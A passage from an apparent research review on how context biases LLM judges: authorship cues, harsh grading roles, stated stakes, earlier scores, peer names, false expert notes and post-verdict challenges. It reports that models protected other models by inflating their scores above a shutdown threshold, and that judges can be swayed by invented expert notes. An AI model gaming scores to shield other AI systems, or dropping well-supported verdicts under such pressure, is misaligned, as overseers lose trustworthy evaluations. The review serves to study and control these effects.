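Song excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the results file, so nobody could confirm that the model had written them. Including that run would have made all three comparisons significant. The records for the other runs don't contain the model's raw output either.

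The reviewers with the full conversation also wrote in Korean, while the others wrote in English. This may have helped the English reviewers if the model reasons better in English. But the scoring program compared the reviews with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some of the errors the English reviewers found. Another limitation is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. A model may find its accidental mistakes harder to notice because they come from the same misunderstanding as the draft.

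### What a fresh conversation removes

Starting a new conversation removes the appearance that the judge wrote the draft, but it also removes the discussion that led to the draft, any earlier scores or praise, and any pressure from the user. It also shortens the prompt, which could affect the judgment by itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had models continue nearly finished chains of reasoning with or without extra text in the prompt. When the extra text was long, 46% of the continuations ended the reasoning, compared with 21% without it, and the continuations contained fewer words associated with self-checking, such as "wait". A judge in a long conversation might therefore check less carefully even if someone else had written the draft.

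Telling the judge to disregard the earlier conversation may not be enough. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways of undoing the influence of a user who had pressed a false claim. While the old conversation remained in the prompt, telling the model to start afresh or having the user retract the claim restored normal performance in only two of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Deleting or truncating the conversation worked in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11. The study did not test authorship, but it is a reason to move a draft to a new conversation rather than ask the judge to forget having written it.

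To isolate the effect of implied authorship, an experimenter should keep the judge, background and instructions the same and vary only whether the draft appears in the user's message or in the judge's earlier reply. The experimenter should also use drafts the judge actually produced, since text inserted as if the judge had written it can hide the bias.

In ordinary reviewing, a judge that sees only a finished memo can't tell that the client wanted it under 200 words or had already rejected one of its proposals. The new conversation should therefore include the brief and any later corrections the output must satisfy, but not the old scores or the author's defence of the draft. It also needs a new request for a verdict, and the wording of that request can affect the score too.

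## What the judge is told about its task and its consequences

Besides the output to be judged, the judge's prompt can contain three kinds of information. The first is a role or a standard, such as "you are a strict examiner" or "reject any answer with a factual error". The second is material to check the output against, such as the original instructions, a source document or a reference answer. The third is a claim about what the verdict will cause, for example that a low score will lead to the retraining of the model that wrote the output.

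Grading standards and reference material are normally part of the task, because a judge needs to know what counts as good to mark an essay and needs the article to check a summary. They become confounds when they differ between the things being compared. If only one of two judges has the rubric, the difference between their scores partly reflects their different prompts. A role such as "strict examiner" is harder to classify, because it sets a tone but leaves open which faults matter, and two judges may interpret it as different standards.

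A judge may need to know what a mistake would cost. For example, the reviewers in the code-review experiment with model names couldn't have decided whether to test without knowing the cost of a test and of a merged bug. But the consequences for the model that wrote an answer don't affect whether the answer is safe or correct, so a verdict that changes with that information fails the fixed-output test.

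### Strict graders

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, separated the tone of a role from the rules that came with it. Their judges marked code that 570 students wrote for a computer-vision exam. Two human graders had already marked each student's code independently, and their scores differed by an average of 2.61 points on a 35-point scale. When the prompt called the judge "a strict but fair teaching assistant", the scores from 17 open-weight models differed from the human average by 2.85 to 7.49 points.

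The researchers then changed only that preamble. They called the judge "a HARSH teaching assistant" and added instructions to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never give partial credit if the task doesn't run correctly. The average error reached at least 8 points for 14 of the 17 models, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

The two rules caused most of the error. Replacing "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR" while keeping both rules moved the error by only 0.94 to 2.15 points across five models, in no consistent direction. Even when the prompt called it a "FAIR" assistant, Mistral-Small-24B was off by 25 points, about what a grader would get by failing everyone. In a test of three models, the harsh opening without the rules moved the error by less than two points, while the ban on partial credit alone made two of them stop grading.

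Some of the drop was correct under the rules. But the students averaged about 26 points out of 35, and a grader who applied the ban correctly would still give marks for tasks that ran. The ban also contradicted the rubric, which required partial credit. In two runs that the researchers annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions scored at zero had a written explanation that listed partial credit. Habibullah and colleagues don't treat this conflict as the proven cause, because removing the rubric's breakdown of marks made the collapse worse.

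On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had marked too generously under the ordinary prompt, so the harsh rules cancelled part of their error. Someone who tested them only on this exam might conclude that strictness makes a better judge. The preamble affected the leading closed models less. On the first exam, GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

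Roles can matter much less when the judge is given the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small open-weight judges six roles, including a strict and a lenient one, and had them mark answers to questions with known solutions. When Qwen3-14B gave its verdict immediately, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points between roles. Weaker judges varied more, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 10.2 points in the lenient role. Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points in the strict role when it reasoned at length, but only 1.4 when it answered immediately.

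Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the models that gave everyone zero in the exam experiment, yet its quick verdicts lost only 0.1 points under the strict role here. A judge that passes one test of this kind may therefore still be affected by a differently worded role on another task.

A role's effect is hard to interpret without a gold label. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave conference papers a score of 8 at a 57.7% higher rate when reviewing as a "PhD student" than with no role, while GPT-4o was most generous as an "industry expert". That comparison does not show which role produced the better reviews.

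### Asking for explanations and repairs

Developers often ask a judge to explain its verdict, hoping to make it more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that such requests can instead make it reject more correct work. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

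| Reviewer | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

The request for an explanation increased wrong rejections in three models and slightly reduced them in the other two. All five rejected more correct code under the longest prompt than under the shortest. They also accepted fewer faulty programs, but this improvement could be very small compared with the increase in wrong rejections. GPT-4o went from accepting four faulty programs and rejecting 43 correct ones to accepting no faulty programs and rejecting 120 correct ones.

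Jin and Chen suggest that richer prompts lead models to check the code more thoroughly. However, the longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. A simpler possibility is that telling a model to explain and repair faults implies that there are some. The longest prompt asked for an explanation only if the answer was "NO", which may have strengthened that impression. It also told the reviewer to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, so the extra rejections can't be attributed to the request for a fix alone.

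In 48% of the 4,190 wrong rejections that came with a reason, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that the task had never stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A developer may find such explanations persuasive, so running the program's tests is a safer check than asking the judge for more detail.

### Prompt, scale or model

The code reviewers included several older models, but newer models also become stricter with longer prompts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one experiment, the judges saw 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with the correct answers, and decided whether each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses was correct. The experiment combined the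 ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, giving 60 judge designs.

The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the prompt, but the kind of mistake they made did change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, which had detailed instructions and more examples. An average judge made about 21 errors, so these rates mean roughly 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections with the shortest prompt, compared with 11 and 10 with the longest.

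The next table shows the average effect of changing one feature of the judge while keeping the others fixed. The ambiguous items are the 47 on which fewer than 90% of the designs agreed.

| Feature changed | Verdicts that changed, all items | Verdicts that changed, ambiguous items | Change in leniency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% | 2.3 |
| Prompt detail | 2.5% | 17.5% | 18.1 |
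| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% | 23.2 |

Reasoning effort had no significant effect on any of these measures, so its row gives a rough idea of the noise. Changing the prompt altered only slightly more verdicts than changing reasoning effort did, but it shifted them in a consistent direction. Changing the model had the largest effect in every column.

The accuracy figures deserve some caution because, for the other 553 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own majority verdict as correct. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as a right answer. This matters less when comparing prompts, since a shared mistake doesn't distinguish one prompt from another.

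Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the dominant source of variance in both of their experiments, but their figures support this less clearly in the second, where judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Changing the rating scale moved a judge's average error by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.11 for changing the model and 0.10 for changing the prompt. Most of the scale's effect came from toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, which were 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because judges treated zero as "neutral". The model did have the most influence on whether ratings came out too high or too low.

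The models' ranking also depended on the prompt and scale. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with human raters in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth in two others. Giving two judges the same prompt and scale removes one confound, but which one agrees more closely with human raters may still depend on the prompt and scale chosen.

### Withholding the material

A judge may look unreliable because it lacks the information it needs to assess a reply. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. It caught the error when it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot.

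The researchers measured this on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. They scored three judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, yet the worst judge with the documents scored well above the best one without them. We would therefore learn little about the judges from a comparison in which only one had the documents.

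Withholding material from a judge can do further harm when a model revises its work in response to the verdict. In a test on IFEval, whose instructions can be checked by a program, the original replies satisfied 84% of the constraints. After the models revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen only the reply, the figure fell to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise the original replies raised it to 87%, and giving them a correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but hiding only the constraints lowered the figure nearly as much in an exploratory version of the test.

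Giving a judge more text doesn't always help. A plausible but wrong document, used as a placebo for the real source, raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. (These counts are high partly because they combine complaints from three runs.) On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, perhaps because judges treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Providing only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall, the share of real errors that the judge found.

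All three authors work for the company Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository, so an independent replication would be valuable. They do report that 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the criterion they had set, and that most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The LLM-AggreFact result is among the more secure because it relies on existing human labels and not on another model to match complaints with errors.

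### Telling the judge what will happen to the author

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the third kind of information. They used 1,520 fixed responses, ranging from safe answers and refusals to subtly and overtly harmful ones. Three open-weight judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. In each of the other conditions, the judges were told one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

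Gupta and colleagues conclude that telling judges the stakes makes them more lenient. In their headline result, DeepSeek-R1-32B judged subtly harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of dangerous requests. It flagged 33.1% of the responses as unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment, a condition the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. They had expected the threat of permanent removal to produce the most leniency, but it lowered the figure by only 2.3 points.

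Their main statistical test covers 72 comparisons with the baseline on HarmBench and WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts. They count 58 as lenient, which would be very unlikely if leniency and strictness were equally probable. But this total includes comparisons with no change, and their detailed results give a slightly different count.

| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
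|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Leaving out the ten unchanged comparisons gives 46 lenient and 16 strict. That would still be strong evidence if the comparisons were independent, but all three stakes conditions share one baseline. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the baseline run, all three conditions would look lenient. Averaging the three conditions leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are lenient, five strict and two unchanged. A one-sided sign test then gives p ≈ 0.008, but even that overstates the evidence because the three judges saw the same responses.

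Nearly all of this evidence comes from HarmBench, where 11 of the 12 averages are lenient and none is strict. On WildGuard, six are lenient and five are strict. The test also leaves out the MT-Bench responses, where the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 12.5 points fewer of the flawed answers in the deployment condition, a larger drop than the headline result, but the judges flagged refusals more often in all nine comparisons.

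The appendices describe neither a repeated baseline nor a placebo sentence. A repeated baseline matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a temperature of 0.6, while the other two judges ran at zero. If a fifth of its verdicts on 150 responses changed by chance between runs, the share flagged as unsafe would vary with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The 9.8-point drop is probably more than noise, although it is one of the largest of many results. Shifts of two to four points in a single group could easily be chance.

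Each stakes prompt added two sentences under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the first described the evaluation, in one case as "a critical safety audit". The average shift was −3.0 points when the stated consequence was retraining, −2.6 for removal and −3.0 for deployment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. But the added text itself could also have caused the similar shifts, whatever consequence it described. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that rewording a judging prompt without changing its purpose moved about 30% of scores by one point. A placebo prompt with the same heading and an irrelevant fact, such as where the results will be stored, would help separate the two explanations.

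Repeating prompts and paraphrasing them are practical controls. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used both, though it studied models giving advice rather than judging. Stating a probability as a chance of gain rather than of loss, or the reverse, changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The effect persisted across repeated prompts and conversational paraphrases, and it was larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

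Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the stakes and found none. They report this for 4,560 judgments, though their detailed tables account for only 3,460. The search terms included everyday words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". It would be surprising if thousands of passages of reasoning about harmful requests never contained one of these words, even by coincidence, so the search may not have worked. Adding a few mentions to the text and checking that the search finds them would test this. It is still plausible that the reasoning never mentions the stakes, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges rarely mention the author labels that sway them.

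Other evidence suggests that models can respond to another model's fate. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models act to protect other models. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), this included inflating weak models' scores to keep them above a shutdown threshold. Those models were carrying out longer tasks as agents, so the result doesn't show how much one sentence about stakes would affect an ordinary judge.

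Whatever the size of the effect, judging safety or correctness doesn't require information about what will happen to the author, so the simplest control is to leave it out. If wrong acceptances are especially harmful, the developer can state in the standard how much doubt justifies a rejection. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends treating all of the judge's input as part of the evaluation protocol and reporting it, including text that nobody meant as an instruction, such as a score left over from an earlier call.

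## Earlier verdicts, other agents' opinions and later challenges

A judge that works as one step in a sequence may see other opinions alongside the output it is scoring. When a system sends rejected drafts back for revision, the judge of the second draft may see the first draft's score. In a pipeline of several agents, the judge may see the agents' discussion or a note from a reviewer who screened the work first. If the conversation continues after the verdict, someone can dispute the verdict and ask for another.

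An earlier opinion can be good evidence. A comment like "The function fails on an empty list" gives the judge something to check, and a reviewer with a good record deserves some trust. Some tasks consist entirely of combining opinions, as when a model reads several peer reviews and recommends whether to accept a paper. Even then, the order of the opinions can affect the result. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each review counted towards the final decision. The first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees, though with only 50 papers the difference could be chance.

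The problem arises when someone counts the later verdict as a second, independent opinion. Suppose the second judge would have given a score of $x_2$ unaided, but moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the first score, $s_1$:

$$s_2 = (1-\lambda)\,x_2 + \lambda s_1$$

If the first score is two points too high and $x_2$ is correct, the average of the two independent scores is one point too high. If the second judge moves halfway toward the first score, the average is 1.5 points too high. The two scores are then one point apart instead of two, so they look more reliable even though their average is less accurate.

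### A low score from an earlier attempt

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether judges move in this way. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The answers covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. In the first condition, the judge saw no information about earlier attempts. In the second, the prompt said that the answer was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. The total effect is the sum of two steps:

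$$\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{plain}} = (\mu_{\text{revision}} - \mu_{\text{plain}}) + (\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{revision}})$$

For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average scores in the three conditions were 5.00, 4.80 and 4.36. The revision notice therefore accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop, and what the third prompt added accounts for the other 0.44.

The second step can't be attributed to the score alone, because the third prompt also added the attempt number and changed the layout. "Attempt 4" suggests that the work has already failed three times. Any score below the pass mark, whether 1.0 or 3.9, also implies an earlier failure. The paper acknowledges that separating these effects would require another condition with the same layout but an irrelevant number.

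Across all 20 answers, the total effect was clearly negative for seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, but Llama-3.3-70B by only 0.03. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The average drop was about 0.3 points in three of the categories and only 0.05 in code review.

Changing only the earlier score is a better test of whether its value matters. On the piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score began with a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.27 points.

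The researchers tested two remedies on the same summary. They told the judge either to analyse each criterion before scoring or to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers.

| Added instruction | Average with no metadata | Average with an earlier score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
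| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the value of the earlier score no longer affected the new score, but showing an earlier score still lowered the new one, by slightly more than without the warning. The judge may have ignored the number and still inferred that the draft had failed. The analysis instruction seems to have made the drop larger, but mostly by raising the score the judge gave when it saw no metadata. These results come from one judge and one summary.

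The warning worked better on a company's data, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. Seeing a false label from an earlier check lowered its accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the false label. On 222 other messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time with no metadata, 23.0% with only the revision notice and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's label.

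In both groups, every label GPT-4.1 was given was wrong, so the experiment measures only the harm from wrong labels. The real classifier was right about half the time, and its correct labels might have helped.

### Did the answer change, or only its rating?

A discussion among agents can affect both the judge and the answer being judged, whereas an earlier score can affect only the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates the two effects. Four small models each answered factual questions, read statements attributed to six named people, and answered again. The statements all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges then rated the new answer from 1 to 5, once with the statements visible and once without them (blind).

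Let $R$ be a judge's rating. The change that an evaluator would see is

$$R_{\text{visible}}(\text{new}) - R_{\text{blind}}(\text{old}) = \underbrace{R_{\text{blind}}(\text{new}) - R_{\text{blind}}(\text{old})}_{\text{the answer changed}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{visible}}(\text{new}) - R_{\text{blind}}(\text{new})}_{\text{the rating changed}}$$

Suppose an agent correctly says that swallowed gum passes through the body, and a judge gives this answer a 5. After reading six wrong opinions, the agent says that the gum stays in the body. The judge gives the new answer a 2 when it can't see the opinions and a 3 when it can. An evaluator who had only the 3 for the new answer would report that the discussion lowered the score by two points, although the answer became three points worse.

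The experiment showed both effects. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each new answer supported the wrong claim. The average estimate was 14.2% when the agent answered again without reading any opinions, 32.6% after it read six wrong opinions and 9.0% after it read six right ones.

The researchers summarised each judge's reaction to the opinions with a coefficient, $\gamma$, which is positive if seeing the opinions makes the judge rate answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. On TruthfulQA, $\gamma$ was 0.64 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for the other four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. The same discussion would therefore look more harmful to an evaluator who used Mistral-7B than to one who used GPT-4o.

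The coefficient $\gamma$ doesn't show whether a judge follows the majority, because it averages over agents that adopted the six people's wrong opinion and agents that resisted it. A judge that followed the majority would raise its ratings of the first group and lower its ratings of the second. Separating answers that agree with the six people from answers that don't would test this directly. The statistical model also has no term for a general shift in ratings that any visible discussion might cause.

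A reference answer would have helped these judges more than a discussion. Without a reference answer, they gave known correct answers an average rating of 3.91 and known wrong answers 2.32. With the correct answer in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. If the discussion might contain something useful, the paper suggests having the judge rate the answer before seeing the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes its rating.

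### Who said it

Agents in a discussion may respond to who gave an answer as well as to the answer itself. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. When two agents disagree, conformity is the probability that an agent adopts its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it repeats its own. In their model, the difference between the two is

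$$C - O = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

Here $a$ is the weight the agent already gives each answer, $w$ is the extra weight an answer gets because of who gave it, and $A$ is the total weight. Removing the labels that show which answer is the agent's own should make the two $w$ terms equal, leaving only the difference in belief. The identity bias coefficient is therefore $C - O$ with the labels minus $C - O$ without them.

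With the labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without them, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. The coefficient is the difference between these two gaps, 58.4 points. It was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the labels usually made agents defer more to their peers.

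Some of this deference is useful, because the peer may be right. On the medical questions, removing the labels made Qwen2.5-32B agents 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing a right one.

Removing the labels may not fully hide who wrote each answer. Because the agents were copies of the same model, Choi and colleagues expected $C - O$ to be near zero without labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions it was −15.7 points, so the agents still favoured their own answers, perhaps because they recognised their own wording. These agents were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the effect may differ in size for judges.

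In a larger pipeline, names can reach an agent by several routes. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, examined TRUST, a system that scores the rhetoric of political statements. A fact-checking model sends its findings to three scoring models, which act as critical, balanced and charitable advocates. If their scores differ enough, each advocate sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. A supervisor then takes the median. The models' names travel along three routes:

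- from the fact-checker to the advocates
- from the advocates to the supervisor
- from each advocate to the others before they revise their scores

The supervisor is a formula that names can't sway, so the experiment could test only the first and third routes. Dietrich measured how far the advocates moved towards their peers' average score when names were visible and when they were hidden. In the table, a positive effect means visible names increased this movement. The last column compares the two sets of runs in which every name was visible.

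| Advocates | Effect when names are hidden between advocates only | Effect when names are hidden on both routes | Difference between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | −0.009 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Three Gemini models | −0.018 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| Three GPT models | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

Hiding names only between the advocates made identity bias look absent. Dietrich attributes this to the two routes having opposite effects that cancel. A simpler explanation is that the fact-checker's name was visible in both conditions, so its effect couldn't appear in the difference between them. The figures in the first column are too close to zero to show an opposite effect.

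The effect that appeared when both routes were closed is uncertain. Dietrich notes that none of the differences is statistically significant, and runs with identical settings differed by as much as 0.062. Only the GPT result is much larger than the difference between GPT's identical runs. The reason for closing every route doesn't depend on these numbers, because a test that leaves a route open in both conditions can't measure what passes through it.

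### False notes to judges with tools

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges rely on others' opinions even when they can run code or query a database to check for themselves. Four judges decided whether an AI agent had completed its task. They could read the full record of the agent's work and use tools to inspect the result. The tasks included database changes, web research and software repairs, and each had a gold label. The judges first decided each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

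| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Right verdicts lost to a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

The share of right verdicts lost ranged across sets of tasks from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% (36 of 47) for Qwen3 on databases. Opus, the most accurate judge without a note, lost the most right verdicts when given one. But all four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so they weren't simply following the note.

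Some deference would be reasonable, because the judges could not detect that the expert was invented. Suppose real notes are right with probability $r$, their errors are unrelated to the judge's, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing. Over the same set of tasks, Opus would then gain $150r$ correct verdicts and lose $287(1-r)$. The notes would improve Opus's verdicts overall if they were right more than 66% of the time, and Sonnet's if they were right more than 49% of the time. A developer with accurate reviewers might get better verdicts by showing their notes to the judge, though the verdicts would no longer be independent of the reviewers.

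That argument doesn't apply once a judge has found decisive evidence. In one case, the agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, then failed the work with the explanation "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. By their count, it explains 75% of the cases in which Opus lost a correct verdict and 67% of those in which Sonnet did. In the remaining cases, the judge invented a fault or stopped investigating too early. Three language models, including Opus 4.7, sorted the cases knowing the correct verdicts, so the percentages also depend on model judges.

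The two Claude judges lost more correct verdicts when they took more steps, and Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to investigate further won't prevent this. But the judges chose how many steps to take, and difficult cases probably need more, so difficulty could explain the losses. Assigning step limits at random would show whether extra investigation helps.

The wording of the note also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet examined failed work and marked which types of error it contained. Brown and colleagues then gave it notes about types it had left unmarked and measured how many it now marked as present. Sonnet marked 65% when the note stated that the errors were there, but only 22% when the note asked it to check for them. The figure was 80% when the note cited a domain expert as its source and 38% when it cited an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a source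 but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length, so the extra text alone doesn't explain these results. A developer who wants to pass on a suspicion can therefore reduce its influence by phrasing it as something to check.

Telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable, and that it should reach its own conclusion, reduced the share of its right verdicts that became wrong from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that Sonnet corrected from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote this instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other kinds of notes.

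### Challenges after the verdict

A judge's verdict can also be challenged after it is given. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in 100 pairs, then tested whether their verdicts would change. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the rejected answer changed 49%. An appeal to experts was the most effective challenge, changing 74%.

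Where human preferences were available, 64% of these changes made the verdict worse, though some were corrections. The judges were more likely to abandon a verdict that disagreed with people (54%) than one that agreed (45%), but most of their original verdicts agreed. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify the fragile verdicts, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for all of them.

If the challenge always opposes the judge's verdict, an experiment can't show whether the judge is moving towards the proposed answer or just abandoning its own. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which the challenge favoured one of the answers regardless of what the judge had chosen. In this version, 19.4% of verdicts changed. The judges chose the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request.

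If the neutral request again left the verdicts unchanged, about 53 of the 116 changes were towards the answer the challenge favoured and 63 were away from it. That means, surprisingly, that the judges must often have abandoned a verdict that the challenge supported. The challenges expressed doubt or reported that experts disagreed, and the judges may have taken this as a sign that the verdict was wrong, whichever answer the challenge favoured. But this doesn't explain why challenges against the verdict changed it 49% of the time in the first experiment and, by the same calculation, only about 18% of the time in the second. Until someone explains that gap, 49% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary objection would succeed.

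The content of an objection can also be confused with its timing. SycEval, a benchmark of how often models give in to users, had reported that models gave in more when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out that the early objections always named an answer, since there was nothing yet to object to. The two weakest of the four kinds of late objection only said that the model was wrong. They added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, which splits the original comparison in two:

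$$\text{early} - \text{late} = (\text{late, named} - \text{late}) + (\text{early} - \text{late, named})$$

The first bracket is the effect of naming an answer, and the second is the effect of timing when both objections name an answer. The table gives both as percentage-point changes in how often the model ended up with the user's answer.

| Model and type of question | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
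|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the original comparison would show early objections working better than late ones by 31.4 points. When both objections named an answer, the early one worked worse, and the same reversal appeared in both tests of Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate timing, because both multiple-choice prompts asked why the user's answer was correct, but only the late one also told the model that it was wrong.

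These models were answering questions, and nobody has yet run the same comparison on judges. Each of Dutta and Moharir's challenges disputed the verdict and also favoured an answer, so either could have caused the changes. Separating the two effects would require one follow-up that only disputes the verdict and another that only favours an answer. In ordinary use, a developer who receives a specific objection can ask a judge to check it in a fresh conversation, without mentioning the first verdict or who disagreed with it.

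## When the same models write, review and grade

Developers often have one model (the writer) draft a piece of work and another (the reviewer) check or correct it. They can measure what the reviewer adds by comparing the work before and after the review, but the result depends on which model wrote the drafts. A stronger writer leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct work that the reviewer could break.

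### Fix rates and break rates

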